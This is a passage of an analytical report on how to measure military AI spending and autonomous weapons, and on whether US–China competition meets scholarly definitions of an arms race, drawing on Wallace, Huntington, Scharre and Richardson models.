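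A delivery total would be useful, but it would not measure how much autonomy Replicator produced. The programme was supposed to let many drones of different types work together, and Defense One reports that it failed to obtain software that could command them. If it had delivered 3,000 drones that each needed a pilot, a count of units would include all of them as "autonomous" weapons unless it was limited to drones that could coordinate with each other.

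The same applies to Replicator's successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Its $54.6 billion request for 2027 is the amount the Pentagon wanted to spend, so dividing it by the price of a drone would not show how many drones have been ordered.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Ukraine has the opposite problem. It has drones with autonomous functions in combat, but the public evidence doesn't show how many.

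Terminal guidance is the most important function here. A pilot flies a small attack drone by video until it is close to its target, where the radio link often fails because of jamming or because the drone has dropped behind trees or buildings. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target on the screen before the link fails, and software on the drone steers it the rest of the way.

The simplest guidance software keeps a marked patch of the image in the centre of the picture, without identifying what the patch shows. A more advanced version recognises particular objects. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the defence scholar Michael Horowitz describes an algorithm trained on a detailed set of images of something specific, such as Russian tanks. Such software could find a tank that the pilot had not marked. Sellers could advertise both versions as "AI guidance",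 but only the second could plausibly select a target.

A drone is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive if its pilot has chosen the target. The American Switchblade, on sale by 2020, could already follow a moving target once its operator had designated it. Ukraine's contribution is to do this cheaply and update the software often. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes companies training small models on small datasets, so that the software runs on inexpensive chips and developers can retrain it quickly. A press article reprinted by the Connecticut Debate Association mentions drones that run such software on the Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer.

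These accounts establish that the technology is in use, but there is no reliable current total for the drones that carry it or for how often pilots switch it on. Even with good records, the answer would depend on what one counted. Suppose a brigade launches 1,000 drones in a month:

- 300 carry terminal guidance
- in 120 of those flights, the pilot switches it on
- in 60 of them, the link fails and the drone finishes the attack by itself

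Autonomy's share of the flights is 30, 12 or 6 per cent, depending on what is counted. The 30 per cent figure is the best guide to what the brigade bought, and the 6 per cent figure is the best guide to how much its attacks depended on autonomy. Wreckage could help establish the 30 per cent figure, because a recovered drone may still contain its computer, but only flight records could supply the other two.

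The number of autonomous weapons may soon rise outside Ukraine as well. In March 2026 Ukraine opened its battlefield data to allies for training AI. Military Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield AI data to allies in world first move* (2026) points out that allied governments could field AI-enabled weapons faster without collecting their own combat data. A European drone might then gain target recognition that its government paid very little to develop.

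### Claims, updates and software that isn't a weapon

Many entries in these datasets rely on descriptions from manufacturers, who use "autonomous" loosely. Bode and Watts quote the Israeli company Elbit Systems describing its SkyStriker as "fully autonomous" in finding and striking targets that an operator has designated. The Polish Warmate has a "fully autonomous attack mode" for targets that someone has already selected. Anyone classifying weapons by the word "autonomous" alone would put both in the same class as the Harpy.

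Companies can also play autonomy down. After the UN report on the Kargu-2 in Libya, the head of the drone's manufacturer said the company's autonomous technology was mostly for navigation. The Australian firm DefendTex says its systems will never acquire and attack a target without human authorisation, yet its Drone 40 is one of the eight models with reported target recognition. Both can be true if the software finds the target and a person approves the strike. A coder can at best record the ability and the stated policy in separate columns.

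Some of the organisations behind the datasets want legal limits on autonomous weapons, which gives them a reason to show that such weapons are already common. The cover of the Future of Life Institute's *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) shows Anduril's Altius in a picture from the database Autonomous Weapons Watch. Including the Altius is defensible given what it can do, but a stricter coder would leave it out because its maker says an operator approves each attack.

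Software updates are harder to handle than loose claims because they can make a correct entry wrong. The Pentagon has chosen Shield AI to put its Hivemind piloting software into LUCAS, a cheap American attack drone. Defense One describes a wider plan for software that the military could load onto any cheap drone. American one-way attack drones were already flying in combat over Iran from 28 February 2026, according to Forecast International. A LUCAS with Hivemind and one without it may look identical and have the same name. A dataset that records only the model would have to change the entry for every LUCAS or leave them all unchanged.

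A count of autonomous weapons also misses software that helps people decide what to attack but isn't part of any weapon. SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025) treats these decision-support systems as a separate subject from autonomous weapons. In its review of 2025, SIPRI says that their reported use in Gaza and Ukraine drew particular attention from policymakers. If an army uses AI to pick targets for forty-year-old howitzers, the count won't include that use.

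Such software is also hard to count. One installation might serve a single headquarters or an entire army. The number of people using it, or the share of targets it proposed, would be more informative, but armed forces rarely publish either. Contract records may be a better measure of this software than weapon counts, since it at least has a price.

### When autonomy and spending move apart

A count of weapons and a spending total can have little to do with each other. A hypothetical army buys 1,000 drones a year at $10,000 each and uses them all up. In the first year, 900 need a pilot to steer them all the way, and 100 have terminal guidance. The table shows three possibilities for the second year.

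| | Spending | Drones | Drones with terminal guidance | Share | Models with terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $10 million | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 1 |
| Maker updates the plain model's software | $10 million | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 2 |
| Army orders 1,000 more plain drones | $20 million | 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 1 |
| Army replaces three plain drones with three different prototypes | $10 million | 1,000 | 103 | 10.3% | 4 |

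In the second row, the maker provides the update under an existing support contract, so every drone gains terminal guidance while spending stays flat. In the third row, spending doubles and the share of drones with terminal guidance halves. The last row assumes that the prototypes cost the same as the other drones. Its change would look largest in a dataset of models, where the number of autonomous types quadruples although the army has gained only three drones with terminal guidance.

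The update would also distort some spending estimates. Under the full-cost rule, which counts the whole price of any weapon that contains AI, the army's AI spending would jump from $1 million to $10 million if terminal guidance counts as AI, even though its payments had not changed. To detect this, an analyst would need to know how many drones in service run each version of the software, which armies have good reason to keep secret.

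## What would make military AI competition an arms race

Whether rising AI spending or a growing stock of autonomous weapons is evidence of an arms race depends on how the term is defined. Scholars have proposed several definitions, most of them written with battleships, armies or nuclear missiles in mind, and they lead to different conclusions about AI.

### Wallace's conditions

Much of the argument about AI goes back to the political scientist Michael Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*. Wallace wanted to know whether arms races make serious disputes between major powers more likely to end in war, so he needed a rule for deciding which states were racing. It has four conditions:

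- the military outlays of two or more states grow abnormally fast at the same time
- the rivalry itself causes the growth, not unrelated domestic forces
- the states' foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other
- their military capabilities are roughly comparable

Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. In an arms race, growth exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 20 or 25 per cent.

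To capture growth "at the same time", he smoothed each state's growth rate and multiplied the two. Two states that both grow by 12 per cent score 144. If one grows by 22 per cent and the other by 2, their average is still 12 but the score drops to 44. The method can mislead, because rates of 48 and 3 per cent also score 144, and few people would call that a mutual race.

By this measure, 23 of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71. In a reply also titled *Arms Races and Escalation*, Paul Diehl (1983) criticised Wallace's coding and index and could not replicate the result. Sample (1997) reports in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* that critics also thought the sample of disputes was flawed. These objections mainly affect the claim that arms races lead to war. The four conditions still reasonably describe what people usually mean by an arms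 race.

Measured by total military spending, the United States and China did not meet the first condition in 2025. According to SIPRI, Chinese spending rose 7.4 per cent, above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold for a race, while American spending fell 7.5 per cent.

### More weapons or newer ones

In *Arms Races* (1958), Samuel Huntington defined an arms race as a "progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions with conflicting purposes or mutual fears. In a quantitative race, states add more of the same weapons, and the main policy question is "How much?" In a qualitative race, they replace old weapons with better ones, and the main question is "How soon?"

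Huntington argued that a qualitative race does not normally raise military budgets, because states move money from old weapons to new ones. One of his examples is the Dreadnought, the British battleship that made earlier ones obsolete. British naval spending fell from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, and the estimates for shipbuilding and repairs fell by 17 per cent. These years were in the middle of the Anglo-German naval race, probably the most famous arms race before the nuclear one, so a test based on spending growth would have missed it.

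The choice of years helps Huntington's case. The period begins before the new ship and ends just before 1909, when Britain authorised four extra Dreadnoughts because it wrongly suspected that Germany was secretly building faster than announced. He also cites falling American budgets during the switch to nuclear weapons from 1953 to 1956, but the end of the Korean War must explain much of that fall. Huntington is still right that costs rise sharply when a state tries to keep both the old forces and the new. The Pentagon's 2027 request looks like an attempt to do both, because the money for drones and AI computing came on top of an ordinary budget of $1,100 billion.

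Two of Huntington's other conditions are useful for judging AI competition. The first is that states must set their goals relative to each other. He excludes the growth of the US Navy in the 1880s and 1890s because it apparently had nothing to do with any other navy. Buying AI to cut clerical costs would not count for the same reason. The second is that a race must have two sides. He thinks a "general" arms race among many powers is either a set of two-sided rivalries or not a race at all. By that standard, a "global AI arms race" is the wrong unit to study.

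Second, each side needs information about the other, though the information can be wrong. In 1914 German planners thought the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while French planners thought the German army had 134,000 more than theirs. An overestimate of China's AI spending could likewise lead the United States to spend more on its own.

A later definition, from Peter Asaro's *What is an 'Artificial Intelligence Arms Race' Anyway?* (2019), has no spending threshold. *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?* (Carlo Diehl and Lambach, 2022) summarises it as a mutually accelerating race between states for superiority in the quantity or quality of their arms. Asaro's definition covers the Dreadnought years better than Wallace's does, but it is harder to apply because someone has to decide how much acceleration counts as an arms race.

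### Scharre's case against the term

In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that autonomous weapons could start a "global AI arms race". The phrase spread quickly, which Diehl and Lambach credit partly to the think tank CNAS. The best-known rebuttal, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), is also by a CNAS scholar, Paul Scharre.

Scharre first argues that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. Like electricity or the internal combustion engine, it has uses across the whole economy. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) makes the same comparison. States may well be racing to adopt AI, but the biggest gains are likely to come from civilian uses. Scharre's precedent is the industrial revolution, when military power followed from wealth. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more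 than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by only 7 per cent in Russia.

Scharre's second argument applies Wallace's conditions. He accepts that the United States and China are arguably comparable and interdependent enough to race, but thinks their spending doesn't meet the conditions. Bloomberg Government's keyword count had found about $5 billion of AI research in a Pentagon budget of over $700 billion, or roughly 0.7 per cent. Adding private investment would make the sum much larger, but Scharre replies that most of that money doesn't go to weapons, so including it would make the competition even less of an "arms" race.

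Scharre then argues that military AI competition is a security dilemma, a broader idea than an arms race. In Robert Jervis's 1978 formulation, many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. The others respond, and everyone may end up worse off even if nobody wanted a conflict. Scharre points to the First World War, when German fears about French work on poison gas helped bring chemical weapons into use. This increased the suffering of soldiers on both sides without giving either side much advantage.

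Scharre sees two ways for this to happen with AI. One is that if a rival's machines decide faster than people can, a military may feel it has to take its own people out of the decision, even if the machines decide badly. Automated trading has partly caused sudden "flash crashes" in stock markets, and war has no equivalent of the regulator who can halt trading.

The other is a rush to deploy systems before they are safe. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Scharre worries that talk of an arms race will itself encourage such shortcuts.

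Neither danger would necessarily show up in a budget. Skipping 70 tests saves money, so a military racing to deploy AI could spend less on it than a careful one. The term "security dilemma" may describe the risk better than "arms race" does, but a security dilemma is also harder to detect with spending data.

### Growth is not share

The weak point in Scharre's argument is the 0.7 per cent figure. It is a share, but Wallace's condition concerns how fast spending grows, and spending in a small category can grow very fast.

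Suppose AI starts at 0.7 per cent of a military budget and grows by 25 per cent a year, the top of Wallace's range, while everything else grows by 4 per cent. After ten years, AI spending has risen more than ninefold but is still only about 4 per cent of the budget. Someone looking only at the share could therefore conclude throughout the decade that AI spending was too small for an arms race.

The available growth figures for the United States don't establish whether there is an arms race in AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request grew by more than 40 per cent a year between 2022 and 2024, before inflation, but did not grow in 2025. Taken literally, these figures would mean that the United States was racing for two years and then stopped. For China, the known value of the contracts CSET examined rose by 12.5 per cent, just over Wallace's threshold, but that figure covers only one year.

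Fast growth can also suggest an arms race where there is none, because spending on almost any new technology starts from nearly nothing and so grows by more than 10 per cent a year at first. Armed forces presumably increased their spending on email very quickly in the 1990s, but this is not regarded as an arms race. Wallace's 4 to 5 per cent was a historical average for whole military budgets, so it is the wrong baseline for AI. A better one might be the growth of AI spending in banks or hospitals, which adopt the same technology without a military rival.

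Going back to total outlays, as Wallace intended, doesn't help. In the example above, the whole budget grows by 4.15 per cent in the first year, and it would have grown by 3.97 per cent with no growth in AI spending. That difference is too small to reveal an AI race. Conversely, if Congress had granted the $1.5 trillion proposed for 2027, after a little over $1 trillion in 2026, American outlays could have passed Wallace's threshold by a wide margin even if none of the increase went to AI.

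Scharre was therefore right that 0.7 per cent is small and cannot have been driving the American military budget, but the figure doesn't show whether there was a race within AI.

The general-purpose argument also has a gap, because Britain and France had an arms race in steam warships even though steam power was a general-purpose technology. Huntington describes how France launched a steam-driven ship of the line in 1850 that outclassed anything in the British fleet. Britain answered within two years. By 1858 each had 29 such ships, and by 1861 Britain had 53 afloat to France's 35. The warships were easy to count separately from civilian steam engines, which were not part of the race, and each navy was plainly responding to the other.

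The equivalent today would be a race in particular weapons that depend on AI, such as drones that choose their own targets. Diehl and Lambach similarly distinguish general competition over AI, which they say is certainly not an arms race, from a possible race in lethal autonomous weapons. They also treat a race for superintelligence, which could upset the nuclear balance, as a separate case. In 2022 they considered that a distant prospect, but their judgement looks less reliable now.

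### The adoption competition and the new requests

Scharre repeated his view in an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in October 2025. He put AI at about 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget, again citing Bloomberg's work. "That's not an arms race. That's not even a priority," he said, adding that the real priority was the F-35 fighter, whatever senior officials claimed.

Scharre now calls the contest an "adoption competition". Leading American AI companies may be 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, but he thinks the US military is at least five years behind the American companies, and perhaps ten. A one-year lead in the laboratory then matters very little. The advantage goes to whichever military works out how to use the technology, and he doesn't think it is clear which will.

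The 1 per cent figure is less precise than it sounds. The Pentagon's AI request for 2025 was about 0.2 per cent of American military spending that year, as estimated by SIPRI, while Deltek's keyword count was about 2 per cent. The 2026 request doesn't change the picture much, since the full $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, including whole drones, was 1.4 per cent of the Pentagon's total request.

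The 2027 request is a more serious challenge. AI's share of it was between 0.5 and 7.1 per cent, depending on what counts as AI, and only the strictest definition puts it below Scharre's 1 per cent. The request includes $46 billion for AI computing alone, more than three times what the United States allocated to Virginia-class submarines in 2025, and a government that spent that much would hardly be treating AI as a low priority.

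But it was only a request, and Congress had not granted it by early December 2026. The request also fits Scharre's account better than it first appears to, because a military that was years behind in adopting AI would need computing centres to catch up. Buying them doesn't show that anyone uses them well, so spending can't measure a competition over adoption. The time between a company releasing a model and soldiers using it would be a better measure.

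The request also does not satisfy Wallace's second condition. The Pentagon announced Replicator, its earlier drone programme, as a way to counter China, so that programme was at least a stated reaction to a rival. The much larger drone request for 2027 has other plausible causes, including what the Pentagon has learned from the wars in Ukraine and Iran. To call it one side of an arms race with China, one would have to show that the Pentagon would have requested less if China had bought less.

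### Other names for the competition

Heather Roff, who built one of the early datasets of autonomous weapons, objected to the term before Scharre did. Mecklin (2019), in *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*, quotes her argument that competition in research and adoption across whole economies "is not really an arms race". She also thought that military language could lead governments to adopt policies that make conflict more likely. Chris Demchak, who studies cyberspace, agreed that it wasn't an arms race but was no less concerned. She saw AI as one part of an accelerating contest between the United States and a rising China.

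Nothing in Roff's objection rules out an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, because, as Diehl and Lambach point out, she accepts that these are weapons.

James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, adds that earlier races had simple measures, such as the number of battleships or missiles, whereas AI has so many competing statistics that a careful selection can support any story. That is a good reason to distrust claims about who is winning, but not to think there is no race, since states can compete over things that outsiders find hard to count. Lewis also argues that AI competition is mostly between companies seeking profit, so revenue and market share are the most reliable signs of who is ahead. This argument is about AI in general and has little bearing on a ministry ordering drones.

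Schmid, Lambach, Diehl and Reuter have proposed replacing the term "arms race" with "geopolitical innovation race". They analysed 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union to see whether one side's gain has to be another's loss, who takes part, what motivates the participants, and what they take AI to be. In a pure arms race, one would expect states to act as single units, seek security, treat AI as a weapon and share no gains.

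The government documents don't fit the pattern of an arms race. In *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, a German summary of the work, Schmid, Diehl and Reuter report that governments sometimes treat AI as a contest with one winner and sometimes as a source of gains for everyone. Governments also present themselves as steering networks of companies and universities, and they combine security aims with economic goals and concern for status. They mostly describe AI as a key technology, though one Chinese document mentions AI weapons such as "killer bees".

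This is good evidence of how governments describe AI, but weaker evidence of what their armed forces do. The article cites papers mainly from 2017 to 2021, including a Chinese plan for universities and an EU research programme, where economic aims are to be expected. *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, a summary by PEASEC, the Darmstadt group to which two of the researchers belong, says the article found that chances for cooperation across borders exist "but are rarely used". If states rarely take those chances, an innovation race may look much like the arms race it was meant to replace.

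*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, is more concerned with the effects of the phrase "arms race". In it, Verity Harding accepts that countries will compete over AI but argues that calling this competition an arms race encourages nationalism and shuts out opportunities to work together. The collection as a whole warns that the idea could become self-fulfilling, which would make it dangerous but could also make it true.

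The historian Lawrence Freedman argues in the collection that states can get stuck in competitions that owe as much to domestic pressure as to any real need abroad. Of the collection's points, this one matters most for measurement, because Wallace's definition excludes growth that comes from domestic forces unrelated to the rivalry. Domestic pressure and rivalry are often hard to separate, since a politician who wants a drone factory at home will usually cite China as a reason to build it.

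### Those who think a race has begun

Other writers use the term "arms race" without hesitation. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, argues that AI is changing what determines military power. That may be correct, but it is a claim about what AI can do, and a technology can transform warfare whether or not two states are racing to acquire it.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) offers more specific evidence for its claim that "arms race dynamics are already observable". It says that smaller wars serve as testing grounds, that AI tools proven in battle are spreading to other countries, and that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are already exchanging military knowledge. Huntington's definition allows for races between coalitions, so cooperation among those four is consistent with an arms race but doesn't establish one. The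 spread of AI tools doesn't establish one either, because an army that copies a drone from a war elsewhere may be reacting to its main rival or may just have seen that the drone works.

*The geopolitics of AI-driven arms races*, by Eslami, Vieira and colleagues, examines how armed forces are bringing AI into command systems and doctrine, as well as contests over supply chains. This is close to what Scharre calls an adoption competition, and most of the evidence would fit either term. The disagreement is partly about whether the word "race" requires unusual spending.

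Chatham House (2026) weakens one of the arguments against a race, though it doesn't settle the question. It describes a boom in defence technology and in "dual-use" products, which have both civilian and military customers, and says the line between the two sectors is blurring. Lewis and Scharre both assume the sectors are distinct when they treat most private AI investment as having little to do with weapons. That assumption becomes less safe as AI companies sell more to armed forces.

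### Where the positions disagree

Some of these disagreements are about words, and no amount of data will resolve them. Others concern things that someone could in principle observe:

- Whether American and Chinese spending on military AI, each measured by a fixed rule, grows abnormally fast in the same years. Wallace's definition requires this. Huntington's does not.
- Whether military AI spending grows faster than civilian AI spending. If AI is just another general-purpose technology, armed forces should roughly keep pace with other large organisations or lag behind them.
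- Whether one state's purchases change after new information about the other's, including information that later proves false. Freedman's account would lead one to expect changes that follow elections, factory closures and budget deadlines at least as often.
- Whether AI-enabled weapons replace older ones while the total budget stays flat. This would look like a qualitative race to Huntington and like no race at all to someone using Wallace's threshold.
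- Whether weapons that select their own targets are multiplying on both sides. Roff and Diehl and Lambach leave room for a race here even though they reject the broader phrase.
- Whether armed forces shorten testing or remove human approval because they believe a rival has done so. Scharre's security dilemma predicts this even if spending hardly moves.
- How long it takes a military to put a commercially available model to use, and whether the gap between the two militaries is larger than the gap between their countries' companies. The idea of an adoption competition depends on this.
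- Whether rival states keep sharing research and agreeing on standards. An innovation race leaves room for both, and if they disappeared, there would be less reason to prefer that name to an arms race.

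## Testing for an AI arms race apart from general rearmament

Much of the argument over whether states are in an AI arms race is about whether one state's purchases depend on its rival's. Political scientists and economists have looked for this dependence in ordinary military budgets for decades, usually with a pair of equations by the British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson. The same test could work for AI spending if it also accounted for each state's total military budget.

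### Richardson's two equations

Richardson, a Quaker who also worked on the mathematics of weather, began writing the causes of war as equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets out the model like this:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the arms of two hostile states, and dx/dt is how fast x is changing. Three terms determine that speed:

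- ky is the reaction to the rival. The larger k is, the more a state arms in response to each unit of the rival's arms.
- −ax is what Richardson called fatigue. The more arms a state already has, the more their cost holds back further growth.
- g is a constant "grievance", meaning arming that would go on even if the rival had no weapons at all.

The second equation does the same for the other state, with its own reaction (l), fatigue (b) and grievance (h).

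If two identical invented states have k = 0.2, a = 0.4 and g = 6, their arms stop growing when each reaches 30, because 0.2 × 30 − 0.4 × 30 + 6 = 0. If k then rises to 0.5 for both, each state's arms grow by 15 − 12 + 6 = 9 a year at that level, and by more each year after that. In general, arms level off if a × b is larger than k × l, and grow without limit if it is smaller.

If k is zero, neither state reacts to the other's arms, but each still builds up to 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15. If both start at 5, an observer will see two hostile states triple their arms at the same time.

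Some governments have written a reaction term into policy. Before the First World War, for example, Britain aimed to keep a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. But Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and he didn't think they bound anyone.

### What the tests found

Richardson applied the model to the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, which is one of the patterns the equations can produce, and he took this as support for the model. The support is weak because, as Smith points out, spending can follow the same curve when arms industries expand for internal reasons or when two states are both arming against a third.

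Later researchers had better statistics but little more success. *Arms Race Modeling* tested twelve pairs of spending series commonly described as arms races to see whether one state's past spending helped predict the other's. In most of the pairs, the two states' spending was independent.

*Determining Military Expenditures* (Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, 2009) uses data on 136 countries from 1988 to 2003 to estimate how the share of national income a country spends on its military varies with its income, population, wars and political system, and with the military spending of hostile states. The estimated effect of hostile states' spending was positive but small, and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

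In a version of the model that left out most members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact, countries did spend more when the states around them spent more, whether or not those states were hostile. Dunne and colleagues suggest that countries may want to keep up with their neighbours' latest equipment even when they don't feel threatened by it. If armies buy AI for that reason, their purchases will rise and fall together even without an arms race.

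Even for the Cold War, tests for an arms race give ambiguous results that depend heavily on how the researcher sets up the equations. Many tests on Greece and Turkey have found no clear arms race. *Evidence of asymmetric cointegration between the military expenditures of India and Pakistan* (2008) likewise begins by noting that many specifications and datasets have yielded little evidence of clear-cut races.

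India and Pakistan are the usual exception. Smith reports that a fairly stable action-reaction pattern fitted their spending from 1962 to 1997, then seemed to break down at about the time both became nuclear powers. But the Carnegie Endowment (2012) concluded from missile data that the two countries were "running on different tracks". Pakistan was building missiles to deter an Indian conventional attack, while India was mainly strengthening its deterrent against China.

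If the test doesn't clearly identify the US–Soviet competition as an arms race, it isn't very sensitive and could easily miss an AI arms race too.

### Why reactions are hard to see

Military budgets change slowly, so the best predictor of this year's spending is usually last year's. That leaves little variation for a rival's spending to explain.

Researchers also have to make many choices that Richardson left open. Arms could mean spending in dollars, spending as a share of national income, or numbers of warheads. The reaction might take one year or five. The exchange rate alone can change the estimates. When a test fails, it is unclear whether the theory or one of these choices is at fault, and Smith warns that researchers can keep trying combinations until one confirms what they already believed.

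States may also respond to a rival's weapons by building something different. Smith's example is the contest between castle builders and the makers of siege equipment, in which neither side copied the other. If China answered American drone swarms with jammers and air defences, a test that compared the two countries' AI spending would miss a strong reaction.

This problem could be worse for AI than for tanks. Smith cites an argument by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that some new military technologies have increasing returns, so the leading state gains more from each additional dollar. A state that is behind then has a reason to try another technology. AI may well have increasing returns, because software is expensive to write and cheap to copy. If so, more American spending on AI could lead a rival to spend less on AI and more on something else, such as nuclear missiles.

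Spending may not be the right variable. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* borrows from biology the idea of an arms race in which species, such as predators and prey, keep adapting to each other, and suggests that militaries could have such a race in speed. In a model of that race, x and y would have to measure how many decisions each side hands over to machines.

### The same test for AI spending

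Suppose, though, that someone had consistent yearly figures for AI spending in two rival states. A Richardson-type regression (a method for estimating how one quantity varies with several others at once) could look like this:

ΔAₜ = α + βRₜ₋₁ + λAₜ₋₁ + γΔMₜ + δNₜ₋₁ + εₜ

- ΔAₜ is the change in a state's AI spending this year.
- Rₜ₋₁ is the rival's AI spending last year.
- Aₜ₋₁ is the state's own AI spending last year, which allows for fatigue.
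- ΔMₜ is the change in the state's total military budget this year.
- Nₜ₋₁ is the rival's total military budget last year.
- α is a constant, like Richardson's grievance, and εₜ is whatever the other terms leave over.

The number of interest is β, the reaction effect. If β is 0.1, then an extra $1 billion of AI spending by the rival last year goes with $100 million more growth in the state's own AI spending this year, given the same total budgets. The regression includes the two budget terms because a state that fears its rival's whole army, or is getting richer, will probably buy more of everything. The analyst then swaps the two states and runs the regression again.

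| Result | Most natural interpretation |
|---|---|
| β is positive for both states, with total budgets held constant | A separate AI race |
| β is positive for one state only | One state is reacting to the other |
| β is near zero, and AI spending rises in step with each state's own budget | General rearmament |
| β looks positive, but disappears once the model allows for an outside event | A common cause |

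A test for an arms race is most likely to give a false alarm when a common cause raises both states' spending. Two states might ignore each other, but both conclude from the war in Ukraine that they need more autonomous drones. If both then raise AI spending by 30 per cent a year, each state's spending last year will perfectly predict the other's increase, even though neither is reacting to the other.

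If smaller wars spread battle-tested AI, as Kempkey and colleagues argue, a state could plausibly be responding to a distant war even though its spending appears to follow a rival's.

Researchers can check whether a common cause, rather than a race, explains rising AI spending in the United States and China by adding countries that are rivals of neither. If AI spending in Brazil, Chile and Switzerland jumps in the same years, all five countries are probably responding to something they all saw. Dunne and colleagues describe a version of this test that gives each year its own term in the model, which absorbs anything that affects all countries equally. With only two countries, this can do little to separate a common cause from a race, because either could explain any movement they share. It also assumes that an event affects every country by the same amount, which is doubtful for the war in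 Ukraine, since Poland has more reason to worry about Russian drones than Brazil does.

Holding total budgets constant also has a drawback. If alarm about Chinese AI led Congress to raise the entire American military budget, some of the reaction would be in ΔMₜ, and the regression would count it as general rearmament. This would matter little while AI was around 1 per cent of the budget, but it would matter for a package the size of the 2027 request.

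The Chinese series has a more basic problem, because the usual estimate of China's military AI spending is a fixed share of its equipment budget. If an analyst used that method every year, and also assumed that equipment was a fixed share of the total budget, AI spending would be a constant fraction of the total. Controlling for the total would then leave no variation in AI spending to test. The regression is useful only if the AI figures come from yearly data on AI purchases.

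### Tests on AI data so far

No one appears to have published this regression, or anything close to it, for military AI spending. A few works address a related question with other data.

*The Military AI Competition Between the United States and China* (Karaca, 2026), a master's thesis at Middle East Technical University in Ankara, is the study closest to this subject. It sets four conditions for an arms race: a dispute over the balance of power, a military relationship between the two states, a new technology that makes new weapons possible, and a sudden, continuing rise in defence spending on both sides. Karaca finds that the United States and China meet only the first three, and concludes that they are not in an AI arms race. However, the spending test uses total military expenditure, and AI spending is too small a share of that total to show up. The result is therefore good evidence against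 a general US–China spending race, but very little evidence about one in AI.

Shkurti Özdemir (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence 'Arms Dynamics'*, compares Barry Buzan's three explanations for why states arm: reaction to a rival, domestic pressures, and advances in technology. Shkurti Özdemir concludes that external threats and domestic motives both drive the US–China contest but that technology is the main force, and prefers the term "arms competition". This is a qualitative judgement, not an estimate of how strongly each country reacts to the other. If it is right, a regression on two countries would be especially misleading, because progress in AI reaches both at about the same time.

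The closest statistical test concerns civilian research. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) measures each country's share of the world's AI papers. China's share rose from 4.9 to 35.9 per cent over the period, while the American share fell from 27.6 to 12.0 per cent. The study then uses a Granger test, which checks whether a forecast of one country's figures based on its own past improves when another country's past figures are added.

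It ran the test twelve times, once in each direction for every pair among China, the United States, the European Union and India. The American share helped predict the Chinese one (p = 0.017, meaning that a result at least this strong would turn up 1.7 per cent of the time if there were no link). The EU's share helped predict the American one (p = 0.039). The evidence that China's share helped predict the American one fell just short of the usual 5 per cent threshold (p = 0.061).

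These results are weak. Twelve tests at the 5 per cent level would produce 0.6 false positives on average by chance, and no pair meets the standard corrected threshold of 0.0042. The shares also add up to 100 per cent, so when China's share rises, the combined share of the others must fall. China's increases in 2004, 2006 and 2022 coincided with the three largest American decreases, but this may be a result of the fixed total rather than rivalry. The study presents its results as hypotheses for later work.

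Military researchers could avoid the arithmetic problem by measuring each country's AI spending in money or as a share of its own budget, instead of as a share of a world total. They would still have far fewer yearly figures than the study's 26.

### How much of the growth is a bigger budget

One can do something simpler with a single country and two years, which is to ask how much of the growth in AI spending would have happened anyway if AI had kept the same share of a growing budget. Since AI spending (A) is the AI share (s) multiplied by the total budget (M), the change between two years is

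ΔA = s₀ΔM + M₁Δs

Here s₀ is the share in the first year and M₁ is the budget in the second. s₀ΔM is the growth that comes from the larger budget, and M₁Δs is the growth that comes from AI's changing share.

In the United States, for example, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, out of about $1,010 billion for national defence. For 2027, the national defence request is about $1,500 billion. Subtracting $14.4 billion for counter-drone defence and $13.5 billion for logistics from the $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance gives a narrow figure for autonomy of $25.7 billion.

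AI and autonomy made up 1.33 per cent of the 2026 request. The total request then grew by $490 billion. If AI and autonomy had kept the same share, their requested funding would have risen by 0.0133 × $490 billion, or $6.5 billion. On the narrow measure it rose by $12.3 billion, so general budget growth accounts for about half of the increase. Counting the whole technology and autonomy package, at $102.5 billion, gives a different result.

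| 2027 figure used | Rise since 2026 | Budget part | Share part | Budget part as a share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, $25.7 billion | $12.3 billion | $6.5 billion | $5.8 billion | 53% |
| Whole package, $102.5 billion | $89.1 billion | $6.5 billion | $82.6 billion | 7% |

The same request can therefore look like ordinary rearmament with a moderate tilt towards drones, or like an enormous shift of priorities. Using Pentagon totals ($961.6 billion and $1,450 billion) instead of national defence totals barely changes this. The budget part of the narrow rise becomes 55 per cent.

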